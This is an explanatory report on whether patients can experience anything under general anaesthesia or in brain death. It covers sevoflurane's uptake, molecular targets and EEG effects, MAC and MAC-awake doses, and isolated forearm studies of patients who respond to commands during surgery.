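# Consciousness under general anaesthesia and in brain death

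## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient can undergo surgery without experiencing it, remembering it or moving. *General Anesthesia, Sleep, and Coma* (Brown, Lydic and Schiff, 2010) reports that nearly 60,000 patients a day receive it for surgery in the United States. Brain death is the permanent loss of brain function, including the capacity for consciousness, the drive to breathe and all reflexes of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

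A 40-year-old man is breathing sevoflurane, an anaesthetic vapour, through a face mask before an operation. According to emc's *Sevoflurane*, the drug's British product information, adults inhaling concentrations of up to 5% usually reach surgical anaesthesia in under two minutes. He stops answering, his muscles slacken, and he may soon need help to breathe. A woman in intensive care is on a ventilator after her doctors declared her brain dead. Her heart beats and her chest rises and falls with the machine, but she does not move or reply. Brown and colleagues write that anaesthesia deep enough for surgery can functionally approximate brainstem death, since the patient has weakened brainstem reflexes, does not react to injury, has no drive to breathe and depends on others to support heart, lungs and body temperature. The man's state will pass when the drug leaves his body, but the woman's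 is permanent. This report asks what, if anything, either of them could be experiencing.

### Consciousness, connectedness, responsiveness and memory

Consciousness here means subjective experience of any kind, including dreams. Connectedness means that the person experiences their surroundings or what someone is doing to their body. Responsiveness is purposeful behaviour in reaction to a stimulus, such as opening the eyes on request. Explicit recall is the ability to describe an event afterwards. Implicit memory is a trace of an event that affects later behaviour even though the person doesn't recollect the event.

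In ordinary waking life all of these occur together, which is why people treat them as one thing. Robert Sanders and colleagues distinguished consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness for anaesthesia in 2012, and Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, applied the scheme to patients with brain injuries. Their examples show that one can be lost without the others. Responsiveness alone can be lost in sleep paralysis, when a person wakes and perceives the bedroom but briefly cannot move. The same happens to the rare surgical patient who is awake but paralysed by drugs, and who may remember the operation clearly. Memory alone can also be lost, as when some patients squeeze a hand on command during surgery but recall nothing of it afterwards.

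The four things are distinct but not fully independent. A dreamer is conscious without being connected, having experiences that do not include the surrounding room and may be described in the morning. The drug ketamine can produce a similar detachment. But a dreamer does not obey commands either, because nobody can follow an instruction without taking it in. Connectedness cannot outlast consciousness, because it is one form that consciousness takes. Some of the outward signs can remain, however. An unconscious patient may pull an arm away from a painful stimulus by reflex, and patients in a vegetative state, who show no sign of awareness after a brain injury, still open and close their eyes in cycles of sleep and waking.

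Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, set out which combinations to expect in an anaesthetised patient:

| State | Any experience | Experience of surroundings | Purposeful response to command | Explicit recall afterwards | Implicit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsciousness | No | No | No | No | Possible |
| Disconnected consciousness | Yes | No | No | Possible | Possible |
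| Connected consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, probably rare | Possible |

The "yes" for response in the bottom row does not hold for every patient. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026), a person can respond only if they perceive the command, are sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working route from brain to muscle. A connected patient can fail at any step after perceiving the command. Some anaesthetics also block working memory at doses close to those that cause unconsciousness, so a patient might hear the request and forget it before acting. The lack of a response is therefore only weak evidence against connected consciousness, although a response to command is good evidence for it.

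The point at which responsiveness disappears also depends on the stimulus. In *The influence of induction speed on the frontal (processed) EEG*, Obert, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2020) gave 18 patients the intravenous anaesthetic propofol, either quickly or slowly. Patients in the fast group stopped reacting to pain after a median of 90 seconds, and seven of the nine last reacted to a voice and to pain within the same test interval. In the slow group, the median was 834 seconds, and the last reactions to voice and pain were up to three and a half minutes apart. A report that a patient "lost consciousness" at a given moment therefore usually records when the patient stopped reacting to one particular stimulus.

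### What anaesthesia is meant to achieve

Emery Brown and colleagues define general anaesthesia as a state of unconsciousness, amnesia, analgesia (freedom from pain) and akinesia (absence of movement), with stable circulation, breathing and temperature. Brown recalls in Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* (2026) that he wrote a definition because he realised his colleagues had no clear one. He objects to calling the state "sleep", as anaesthetists do to avoid frightening people, and thinks of it as a reversible coma.

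Some definitions of general anaesthesia do not require unconsciousness. Boly, Sanders and colleagues (2013), in *Consciousness and responsiveness*, take the primary aim to be preventing the experience of surgery, and report the argument that a dream unconnected to the operation may be acceptable. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) describes the same goal, which anaesthetists can meet by making the patient unconscious or by disconnecting any continuing experience from the surgery. If a patient dreams of a beach while a surgeon removes her gallbladder, the anaesthesia has succeeded by this standard but failed by Brown's. Bonhomme and colleagues note that when researchers asked people which states they would accept for themselves, answers varied and depended largely on whether they would feel pain or remember anything.

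No single drug has to do all this. Anaesthetists commonly combine a hypnotic such as sevoflurane, which acts on consciousness, with an opioid for pain and a muscle relaxant. Muscle relaxants block the signal from nerve to muscle, which makes it easier to pass a breathing tube and to operate, but they do not affect the patient's capacity for experience. Before anaesthetists adopted them in the 1940s, a patient who was too lightly anaesthetised could move, which served as a warning. Boly and colleagues observe that paralysis rules this out. The anaesthetist must then rely on indirect signs such as a rising heart rate and blood pressure, sweating, tears and changes in the pupils. These signs reflect the body's reaction to injury, and other drugs can mask some of them.

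### From stages to doses

Doctors tried to grade anaesthesia almost as soon as they had it. At the first public demonstration of surgical ether, in Boston in October 1846, the evidence that the patient, Gilbert Abbott, had felt nothing was what he said afterwards. A year later John Snow described five stages of ether anaesthesia, and about a century ago Arthur Guedel reworked the scheme into four: analgesia, excitement, surgical anaesthesia and paralysis of breathing. Guedel held that excitement began with the loss of will and consciousness, so he considered patients in this stage unconscious even though they might thrash about. Obert and colleagues explain that anaesthetists now see little of this stage because a rapid injection takes most patients through it in seconds or minutes.

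For inhaled drugs, a measured dose has largely replaced the stages. A monitor measures the end-tidal concentration, which is the percentage of anaesthetic in the last part of each exhaled breath. This air comes from the small air sacs of the lungs. Once the concentration has been steady for some minutes, it is a fair guide to the amount in arterial blood (LITFL study notes, *Inhalational Anaesthetics*), and so to the amount reaching the brain. While the dose is changing quickly, the concentration in the brain lags behind that in the breath.

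The standard unit is the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration that prevents movement in response to a painful stimulus in half of patients. *The Effect of Pregabalin on the Minimum Alveolar Concentration of Sevoflurane* illustrates how researchers find it. They hold the end-tidal concentration constant, make a standard skin incision and watch for movement. If the patient moves, the next patient gets a higher concentration, and if not, a lower one, until the concentrations fluctuate around the level at which half of patients move.

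Sources disagree somewhat about the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) of sevoflurane. At age 40, emc gives 2.1% and *Discrepant End-Tidal Concentrations of Sevoflurane at the Same A-Line Autoregressive Index Level* gives 1.8%. *Sevoflurane*, a review of the drug, gives 1.58% to 2.05% for middle-aged adults and reports that American studies have found consistently higher values than Japanese ones, which may explain the spread. Age makes a larger difference. In the emc figures, MAC falls from 2.6% at 25 to 1.4% at 80. Adding 65% nitrous oxide to the breathing mixture roughly halves MAC, and opioids also lower it.

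Patients stop responding to commands at doses well below MAC. The dose at which half of people no longer respond is called MAC-awake. Katoh (1993), in *INFLUENCE OF AGE ON AWAKENING CONCENTRATIONS OF SEVOFLURANE AND ISOFLURANE*, studied 39 healthy patients after surgery. The researchers held each patient's end-tidal concentration steady for at least 15 minutes, asked the patient to open their eyes, and lowered the concentration in steps until the patient did. The average waking concentration of sevoflurane was 0.62%, or 0.34 of MAC. It fell with age at about the same rate as MAC, so the ratio stayed fairly constant.

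Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Increased minimum alveolar concentration-awake of Sevoflurane in women of breast surgery*, found nearly the same figure using a different method. They tested women of about 50 before surgery, each at one concentration, which they raised or lowered by 0.2 percentage points depending on the previous patient's response. MAC-awake was 0.60% in 19 normal sleepers and 0.80% in 19 women with sleep disorders. These figures are midpoints for a group, and individuals differ. Both studies brought the dose down from a higher level, whereas people going into anaesthesia typically keep responding at somewhat higher concentrations.

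For 40-year-olds on sevoflurane alone, about 0.6% is the concentration at which half stop answering (MAC-awake), and about 2% is the concentration at which half stop moving when cut (MAC). The emc document gives a maintenance range for surgery of 0.5% to 3%. The lower end is below MAC-awake for a 40-year-old, so other drugs would have to make up the difference. At 80, the same 0.5% would be close to MAC-awake. In practice the dose is often well below a full MAC. *Desflurane Versus Sevoflurane and Postoperative Cardiac Biomarkers in Older Adults*, a trial in Vienna, recorded an average of 0.58 MAC in the patients who had surgery under sevoflurane, which is about 1.7 times MAC-awake.

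MAC is based on movement, and MAC-awake is based on obeying a request. Neither unit was designed to measure experience, and a person can stop moving or obeying requests while still experiencing something.

### Brain waves

The electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is a faint signal, measured in millionths of a volt, and analysts describe it by how fast it oscillates, in cycles per second or hertz (Hz). By convention they divide the range into bands:

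- delta, up to 4 Hz, prominent in deep sleep (some authors treat the part below 1 Hz separately, as slow waves)
- theta, 4 to 8 Hz, associated with drowsiness
- alpha, 8 to 12 Hz, strong in a relaxed person with closed eyes
- beta, about 13 to 30 Hz, associated with active concentration
- gamma, above 30 Hz

Sources differ by about a hertz on the limits of the bands. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* describes the bands as arbitrary and without specific neurobiological meaning, so the difference matters little. Delta waves are larger than beta waves, at 20 to 200 microvolts compared with 2 to 20, according to *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia*, so a shift towards delta means larger as well as slower waves.

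Most anaesthetics cause that shift. Brown and colleagues divide the maintenance of anaesthesia into four phases of increasing depth, based on EEG pattern. In the first, light anaesthesia, beta activity declines while alpha and delta activity increase. In the second, the intermediate phase, alpha and delta activity become stronger at the front of the head than at the back. The third is burst suppression, in which periods of activity alternate with near silence, and the fourth is an isoelectric, or flat, EEG. Surgeons usually operate during the second or third phase. *Multimodal Neuromonitoring During Pediatric Cardiac Surgery* reports that sevoflurane produces slow, delta and alpha waves at 1 MAC, and theta waves as well above that dose.

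The phases are not necessarily a scale of vanishing experience. The intermediate phase resembles the deepest stage of non-REM sleep (sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement periods best known for dreaming), and people can dream in that stage too. Large slow waves therefore do not by themselves show that a person is having no experience.

### Three possible answers

There are three possible answers for the man on sevoflurane. He may have no experience, as most patients expect and Brown's definition requires. He may have experiences that are disconnected from his surroundings, as in a dream. Or he may experience something, possibly the surgery itself, and forget it.

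The disconnected answer has gained support from experiments with other anaesthetics. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), most volunteers whom researchers woke from drug-induced unresponsiveness reported some inner experience. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2023) extends the idea to some surgical patients, but only as speculation, and compares its own volunteers' state to moderate sedation. The forgetting answer remains plausible because, as Boly and colleagues point out, patients respond to commands during surgery far more often than they remember it. Explicit recall occurs in only 0.1% to 0.2% of patients.

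These answers can all be true of one patient at different moments in the same operation, so evidence for one of them at one dose does not rule out the others. Forgetting can also overlap with the other answers, since a patient can forget a dream as easily as a felt incision. The hardest states to tell apart are therefore no experience and a disconnected experience that left no memory. In both cases the patient lies still, does not respond to commands and wakes with nothing to report. Only brain measurements could distinguish the two, and researchers have had to calibrate those measurements against other people's responses and reports.

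The woman on the ventilator will not wake to be asked what she experienced, and no one who met the definition of brain death has ever given a report against which other evidence could be checked. Any conclusion about her has to rest on what her brain can still do and on what a brain must be able to do for there to be any experience.

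## How sevoflurane acts on the brain

The 40-year-old man breathes in sevoflurane, which must pass from gas to blood and from blood to brain before it affects him. The first step is quick because sevoflurane dissolves poorly in blood. The American label, AbbVie's *ULTANE (sevoflurane) volatile liquid for inhalation*, gives a blood/gas partition coefficient of 0.63 to 0.69, which means that at equilibrium a litre of blood holds about two thirds as much sevoflurane as a litre of the gas in the lungs. Because the blood takes up so little of the drug, the concentration in the lungs quickly approaches the concentration in the mask. In seven volunteers it got halfway there in about one minute, compared with four to eight minutes for isoflurane, an older anaesthetic vapour.

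Sevoflurane builds up more slowly in the brain than in the blood. The drug label's figures imply that brain tissue at equilibrium holds about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much sevoflurane as the same volume of blood, so the blood takes some time to deliver it. *Discrepant End-Tidal Concentrations of Sevoflurane at the Same A-Line Autoregressive Index Level* reports that, with 3.5% sevoflurane in the inhaled gas, arterial blood and blood leaving the brain took 38.5 minutes to reach the same concentration. In *Pharmacokinetics of sevoflurane uptake into the brain*, Turner, McCulloch and colleagues discuss measurements from 2003 in which the concentration in blood leaving the brain at first rose faster than expected, then approached the arterial level more slowly than expected, which suggested a barrier to diffusion. Whatever its cause, the lag means that breath readings overstate the concentration in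 the brain early in induction and understate it during waking. Researchers often hold each dose for only 10 to 20 minutes, so their dose figures probably include some of this error.

### Molecular targets

A nerve cell fires when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, and sevoflurane keeps many cells below it. It does this partly by strengthening the response to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. When GABA binds to a GABA-A receptor, a channel opens and negatively charged chloride usually enters the cell. Sevoflurane also opens two-pore potassium channels, so positive ions leak out and the voltage moves further from the threshold. It weakens excitation by inhibiting receptors for glutamate, including the NMDA receptor, and for acetylcholine, a transmitter that helps keep the cortex awake. Recordings from isolated channels establish these actions for sevoflurane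 itself, but do not show which ones matter for consciousness.

Sevoflurane's effect on the brain is usually explained by its action on GABA receptors. *EEG Signature(s)*, a teaching article from the Society for Neuroscience in Anesthesiology and Critical Care (SNACC), attributes the main hypnotic effect to GABA-A receptors. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, dispute this kind of classification. They pooled 310 laboratory studies and estimated the concentration at which each drug has half its maximum effect on each target. For sevoflurane, it was 9.7 micromoles per litre at a potassium channel called Kv1.2, 144 at NMDA receptors and 470 at GABA-A receptors. At the concentration that stops movement, sevoflurane had its largest effect on a two-pore channel called TRESK, increasing its current by 143%.

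These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that sevoflurane acts only through GABA receptors. They don't establish Kv1.2 or TRESK as the site where it produces anaesthesia, however. As Kale and colleagues point out, a weak effect on a common channel may matter more than a strong effect on a rare one, and nobody knows how large a change at any target it takes to alter behaviour.

Genetically altered mice offer a more direct test. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* describes mice with one changed building block in the GABA-A receptor. Propofol and etomidate, another injected anaesthetic, fail to immobilise these mice and have a weaker hypnotic effect on them. The vapours are harder to test this way. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, found that the same mutation only partly removes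 isoflurane's effect on the receptor, so isoflurane could still act through GABA-A receptors when it anaesthetises the mutant mice.

Results for the potassium channels conflict. *Role of TREK-1 in Health and Disease* cites work in which mice without the two-pore channel TREK-1 were less sensitive to sevoflurane and four other vapours. But *TREK-1 and TREK-2 knockout mice are not resistant to halothane* (2023) reports that removing TREK-1, TREK-2 or both did not change the animals' sensitivity. Isoflurane still produced its usual current in their cells, perhaps through other channels.

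Kale and colleagues conclude that anaesthetics act at many sites at once, since no single genetic change has abolished sensitivity to them. They also point out that halothane and isoflurane compete at a two-pore channel called TASK, so if that channel were decisive, the two together should anaesthetise less well than their doses predict. Instead, their MACs add up. This is evidence against TASK as the one key site, but not against every other candidate.

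### From receptors to circuits

Groups of neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus keep a person awake by sending noradrenaline, acetylcholine and other transmitters to the cortex and to the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. *Brain areas modulation in consciousness during sevoflurane anesthesia* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence, much of it from rodents, that inhaled anaesthetics inhibit this arousal system and reduce its output to the cortex.

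Animals still breathing sevoflurane turned themselves upright when researchers injected nicotine, which activates nicotinic acetylcholine receptors, into the central medial thalamus. Blocking Kv1 channels at the same place also restored movement or righting in rats breathing the anaesthetic. Yet a drug that blocks nicotinic receptors did not lower the dose of sevoflurane needed to anaesthetise animals. Sevoflurane therefore probably does not work by blocking these receptors, although stimulating them can evidently override it.

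Sevoflurane also disturbs the relay of signals from the thalamus to the cortex. In mouse experiments described by Lyu and colleagues, it weakened and delayed the cortex's response to electrical stimulation of the thalamus, and higher doses had a stronger effect.

The explanation of how the thalamus and cortex then lock into a rhythm comes from computer models of propofol. In these models, stronger and longer GABA-A currents briefly silence thalamic neurons, which rebound with a burst of firing as the inhibition fades. The burst excites the cortex, the cortex excites the thalamus, and the cycle repeats about ten times a second. This produces an alpha rhythm at the front of the head, which leaves the circuit less able to carry other signals. A separate change in the models silences the thalamic cells that generate the waking alpha rhythm at the back of the head. *Lack of Responsiveness during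 the Onset and Offset of Sevoflurane Anesthesia* (Pavone, Su and colleagues, 2017) extends this explanation to sevoflurane "by proxy".

Guidera, Taylor and colleagues recorded from the cortex and central thalamus of rats in *Sevoflurane Induces Coherent Slow-Delta Oscillations in Rats* (2017). At 2.2% sevoflurane, alpha waves in the two regions matched more closely than in waking, with the thalamus slightly ahead. This gives some support for applying the propofol model to sevoflurane, but it does not show that the loop between the thalamus and cortex causes unconsciousness.

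The human evidence that neurons alternate between firing and silence also comes from propofol. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Patients stopped responding soon after a wave slower than 1 Hz appeared, and their neurons then fired during only part of each wave. Distant areas of cortex fired at different times, so one area was often silent while another was active. Each area could still work locally, but communication between them was interrupted.

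In rats on sevoflurane, by contrast, Guidera and colleagues found that slow waves rose and fell together across the cortex. This may be compatible with the propofol results in people, because the rat electrodes were only millimetres apart. Propofol's slow waves in people are also synchronous over millimetres, and are out of sync only over centimetres. The claim that sevoflurane causes the same fragmentation in people is still an inference from propofol.

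Anaesthetics can also interrupt communication inside a single neuron. The large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex receive feedback from other regions on their far branches. Exciting those branches makes the cell fire strongly in awake mice, but not in anaesthetised ones. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists isoflurane, ketamine and urethane as having this kind of effect. In the paper's own experiment, mouse neurons exposed to sevoflurane gradually lost the ability to fire repeatedly. Blocking the potassium channel Kv1.2 with a toxin restored some of the small currents that precede firing, but not normal firing, so the channel seems to explain only part of the loss.

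Anaesthesia does not simply increase inhibition in the cortex either. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms* cites a study in which GABA transmission in the visual cortex fell in mice on 1.2% isoflurane. Excitation of pyramidal cells was fairly well preserved, while excitation of inhibitory cells declined. The review is useful for connecting such findings, but its single author chose the 119 articles for relevance and did not grade their quality. Much of what it reports about vapours at this level comes from isoflurane in mice.

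### The EEG as the dose rises

Pavone and colleagues recorded EEG from eight healthy volunteers, aged 24 on average, while giving them sevoflurane at end-tidal concentrations of 0.5%, 1.2% and 2.8% for 12 minutes each. They kept their eyes closed and pressed a button when they heard a command or clicks, or felt a painful squeeze of the calf. A stimulus came every five seconds.

The volunteers stopped responding gradually, answering some stimuli and missing others for several minutes. Around the missed stimuli, their waking alpha rhythm was weaker and their frontal beta activity stronger. People falling asleep also lose waking alpha when they stop responding, so its loss does not by itself distinguish unconsciousness from drowsiness. Alpha is also an imperfect guide to responsiveness, because as the drug wore off, some had returned at the back of the head while volunteers were still missing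 stimuli.

At the highest dose, slow waves dominated the recording. A new alpha rhythm had appeared at the front of the head, with about six times the power of the waking alpha rhythm there. The two rhythms share a frequency band but differ in location and size, and probably in origin.

Theta activity appears as the dose approaches 1 MAC. SNACC shows the EEG of a 33-year-old man having a hernia repair. At 0.7 MAC, adjusted for age, he had separate bands of delta and alpha, much as with propofol. At 1 MAC, theta had filled the gap, producing a nearly continuous band of strong activity from delta to alpha. *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial to reduce pediatric anesthesia emergence delirium* describes a further change in children, whose alpha rhythm slows at higher doses and may begin to merge with delta.

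Burst suppression follows at roughly 1.4 MAC in people, according to Guidera and colleagues, which for the 40-year-old would be nearly 3%. Some people need much more. In *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness*, researchers needed around 4.4% to be sure of burst suppression in every volunteer. As anaesthesia deepens further, the silent periods between bursts lengthen, and the EEG can eventually go flat. SNACC reports that when the drug is withdrawn, theta and alpha fade and beta returns before the patient wakes.

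The dose does not fully determine the EEG pattern. SNACC also describes a 28-year-old woman whose alpha rhythm disappeared during gallbladder surgery and returned soon after she received opioids, which suggests that the surgical stimulus had suppressed it. Any monitor that converts the EEG into a score has to account for such changes.

The EEG under sevoflurane also depends on age. *Electroencephalography*, a review of the EEG around surgery, reports that infants on sevoflurane have slow waves but lack the strong, coordinated frontal alpha of adults, and that theta and alpha emerge only at about four to six months. If young infants can be anaesthetised without the frontal rhythm, it cannot be a universal requirement. Pavone and colleagues also cite a study of adults in which the shift of alpha from back to front did not reliably accompany unconsciousness under sevoflurane.

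### What a rat can show

Experimenters cannot ask a rat what it experienced, so they usually test the righting reflex. Guidera and colleagues laid each rat on its side and counted the reflex as lost if the rat did not get all four paws back on the ground. Losing the reflex shows only a loss of responsiveness, as when a patient stops answering, because a rat must be aroused and coordinated enough to turn over. Many papers nevertheless call it "loss of consciousness".

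In the same study, fast activity in the frontal cortex and central thalamus abruptly became less coordinated when the rats stopped moving, so the connection between the two regions is plausibly involved in the loss of arousal. Rats and humans differ in other ways, though. Burst suppression appeared in the rats at 0.9 to 1.1 MAC, well below the human level, and the increase in faster rhythms spread beyond alpha into beta and gamma.

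Even in rats, EEG does not always match behaviour. *Chaos analysis of EEG during isoflurane-induced loss of righting in rats* describes animals in burst suppression whose EEG switched to a wake-like pattern when experimenters clamped their tails, although the rats still did not react.

### How other anaesthetics differ

Much of the research on consciousness under anaesthesia uses other drugs, which resemble sevoflurane to different degrees.

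| Drug | Main target | Typical EEG | Usual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevoflurane | GABA-A receptors, with many others | Slow waves, delta and frontal alpha, with theta near 1 MAC | Unresponsive at surgical doses |
| Propofol | GABA-A receptors, with similar potency at some others | Beta in sedation, then slow waves, delta and frontal alpha | Sedated, then unresponsive |
| Dexmedetomidine | α2-adrenoceptors, which respond to noradrenaline | Slow waves and brief spindles, as in non-REM sleep | Sedated but rousable |
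| Xenon | NMDA receptors, with others | Large slow waves | Unresponsive |
| Ketamine | NMDA receptors | Less alpha and more gamma, with slow waves at higher doses | Unresponsive, often with vivid experiences |

The "main target" column is more certain for some drugs than for others. Kale and colleagues found that dexmedetomidine and ketamine are fairly selective, but that propofol was slightly more potent (less than twofold) at one nicotinic receptor and at the HCN1 channel than at GABA-A receptors. Xenon is even harder to classify. *Role of TREK-1 in Health and Disease* says it acts mostly by blocking NMDA receptors, while Kale and colleagues found its highest potency at AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor. *The cellular mechanisms associated with the anesthetic and neuroprotective properties of xenon* also lists an experiment in which xenon opened human TREK-1 channels.

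Results from one anaesthetic may not apply to another, and ketamine is the clearest example. When surgical patients become unresponsive on ketamine, their alpha activity falls and their gamma activity rises, so a test that looked for strong frontal alpha would miss their unresponsiveness. Reports of vivid experiences after ketamine are also not evidence that people on sevoflurane have similar experiences, because the two drugs put the cortex in different states.

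Propofol is the closest match to sevoflurane in the table, so it is reasonable to use propofol data where sevoflurane data are missing. The match is still incomplete. SNACC attributes sevoflurane's extra theta to its actions outside the GABA system, and Kale and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the two drugs' different sets of targets.

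## Patients who respond to commands during anaesthesia

A patient who has had a muscle relaxant cannot obey a command, even if they hear and understand it. In 1977 the anaesthetist Tunstall wanted to detect wakefulness during caesarean sections, so he kept the relaxant out of one of the patient's forearms, which left her able to move that hand when he spoke to her. Anaesthetists call this the isolated forearm technique. It is the most direct test of connected consciousness during surgery, because it does not depend on what the patient remembers afterwards.

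### How the test works

University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, an outline of a study in adults aged 18 to 40, describes the procedure in these steps:

1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that make the patient unresponsive.
2. Before injecting the muscle relaxant, the team inflates a blood pressure cuff around one forearm to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic (peak) pressure. This stops blood, and the relaxant in it, from reaching the hand.
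3. Just before the anaesthetist inserts a breathing tube, a researcher says the patient's name and asks for a squeeze of the hand.
4. The anaesthetist passes the tube between the vocal cords, which is an intense stimulus. Within ten seconds the researcher starts a second set of commands. A typical one asks the patient to squeeze twice if they are in pain.
5. The team uses a nerve monitor to check that the hand was able to move, and deflates the cuff after 20 minutes.

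Pandit (2025) explains in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the hand stays usable after that because the relaxant has by then bound to muscle elsewhere or left the circulation.

A patient may move a hand without having understood the command. Lightly anaesthetised people jerk their limbs and grimace, and Pandit reports that about 11% of patients in these studies make jerky movements, not always at a painful moment. *Isolated forearm technique*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, therefore counted a response only if a verified movement followed a spoken instruction, or if the patient moved in a way that showed a wish to communicate. It counted random and reflex movements as no response. The pain question is a stricter test than the first squeeze because the patient has to understand a condition, judge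 whether it applies to them, and squeeze the right number of times.

### Responses after intubation

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults during routine care at six hospitals. After the breathing tube went in, 12 (4.6%) responded to command, and 5 of those 12 signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery had explicit recall. The responders' average age was 39, compared with 51 for the other patients. Half of the responders showed signs of a stress reaction, as did 2.4% of the others.

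Among patients who were not on entirely intravenous anaesthesia, those who breathed a volatile anaesthetic before intubation had about one fifth the odds of responding, after adjustment for age, compared with those who did not. The estimate is rough because so few patients responded, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to four fifths. A likely explanation is that a single injected dose starts to wear off while the team waits for the muscle relaxant to work, so the tube goes in as the brain is becoming more responsive. This would be less likely to happen to the 40-year-old man who breathed sevoflurane from the start.

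Lennertz and colleagues followed this with the larger ConsCIOUS2 study of adults aged 18 to 40, at ten hospitals in six countries. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded after intubation: 31 of 232 women (13%) and 6 of 106 men (6%). The New Daily's *One out of ten patients respond to commands under general anaesthetic* (2022) reports that nearly half of the responders also confirmed that they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), though one patient clearly recalled the surgery. Patients who received continuous anaesthesia between the first injection and intubation were again less likely to respond, with a little under half the odds of those who did not.

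The age of the patients explains why the rate was double that in earlier research, though The New Daily suggests the reasons are not yet known. In the 2017 cohort, the rate among patients under 40 was 11%, so the two studies agree. The difference between women and men is less certain because only six men responded. After adjustment, the odds of responding were 2.7 times as high for women as for men, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.6.

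ConsCIOUS2 also tested whether patients were reacting to the meaning of the words. Researchers spoke a nonsense statement as well as a command. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. This is weak evidence that patients understood the command (P = 0.049), and the four who responded to nonsense suggest that a few squeezes in any such study are reactions to the sound of a voice.

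### Why the pooled rate is so much higher

Linassi and colleagues combined 22 studies with 1,131 patients, of whom 393 (34.8%) responded at some point between the start of anaesthesia and the end of surgery. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* still cites this figure in 2026 as evidence that apparently anaesthetised patients can respond. It is a poor guide to an ordinary operation. The counts that Linassi and colleagues list for each study can be regrouped as follows:

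| Patients | Number tested | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 385 | 202 (52%) |
| Other surgery, without the 2017 cohort | 486 | 179 (37%) |
| The 2017 cohort | 260 | 12 (5%) |

Half of the 34 drug regimens in the meta-analysis were for caesareans, in which anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low to protect the baby. Two anaesthetists on the team, who did not know the results, judged 16 of the regimens to be light. Light regimens tended to produce more responses, though the difference was not statistically significant. In one study, 23 of 32 patients responded while on the sedative midazolam and the opioid alfentanil. Its author called the result "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

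The 2017 cohort's figure also covers only one short period after intubation. Many of the older studies went on giving commands during the operation, so each patient had more chances to respond and was reacting to surgery as well as to the tube. The meta-analysis also used a slightly wider definition of a response, which included unprompted attempts to communicate. When a study did not give the time of a response, Linassi and colleagues assigned it to the maintenance phase, which began ten minutes after induction. That may have inflated their figure of 31.2% for maintenance.

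The studies differ so much that their average means little. Only seven were randomised trials, and more than 80% of the variation between regimens in the main comparisons was beyond chance. With that caution, the pooled proportion of patients who responded during maintenance was 18% with inhaled anaesthesia and 48% with intravenous anaesthesia.

One of the 22 studies used sevoflurane in 61 caesareans. Twenty-four of the women responded, but only two during maintenance. Nearly all the responses came in the first ten minutes, when the injected drug was wearing off and sevoflurane was still building up in the brain. A study of 68 gynaecological patients who received both injected and inhaled drugs at the start, and inhaled drugs from then on, found no responses.

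### The BIS values of responders

Some of these studies also recorded the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from forehead EEG. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. In three of the studies that Linassi and colleagues pooled, the typical BIS when patients responded was 60, 61 or 64, at or just above the top of that range. In the 2017 cohort, responders averaged 54 before intubation and 52 after it, compared with 42 and 43 for patients who did not respond, and the two groups overlapped widely. A score between 40 and 60 therefore does not rule out a response.

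Patients responded more often during maintenance when their anaesthetists used a brain monitor to set the dose (57%, compared with 19% without a monitor). This result comes from only four studies, and three of them aimed for a BIS of 55 to 60 or 60 to 70, which takes little anaesthetic. In one of the three, 34 patients received isoflurane at a typical concentration of only 0.3 MAC, and 11 responded. Katoh's patients opened their eyes on sevoflurane at a similar concentration, 0.34 MAC on average, so it is not surprising that some of the isoflurane patients could squeeze a hand.

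### What a squeeze shows

That isoflurane study, by Ian Russell, also started the main dispute about interpretation. Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* reports that a third of the patients moved their fingers when asked, but none did so spontaneously in response to the surgery. Pandit thought this odd, because a fully awake person who could move one hand would surely use it to get help. He proposed that the patients were in a separate state, "dysanaesthesia", in which they perceive events in a neutral, detached way, without pain or distress.

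The pain signals count against describing every responder as "detached". Five of 12 in one cohort and nearly half in the other indicated pain when asked. Nobody asked them whether they were distressed, so perhaps they felt pain without minding it, but then "detached" has to include a patient who is telling a researcher that it hurts. The description fits the other responders better.

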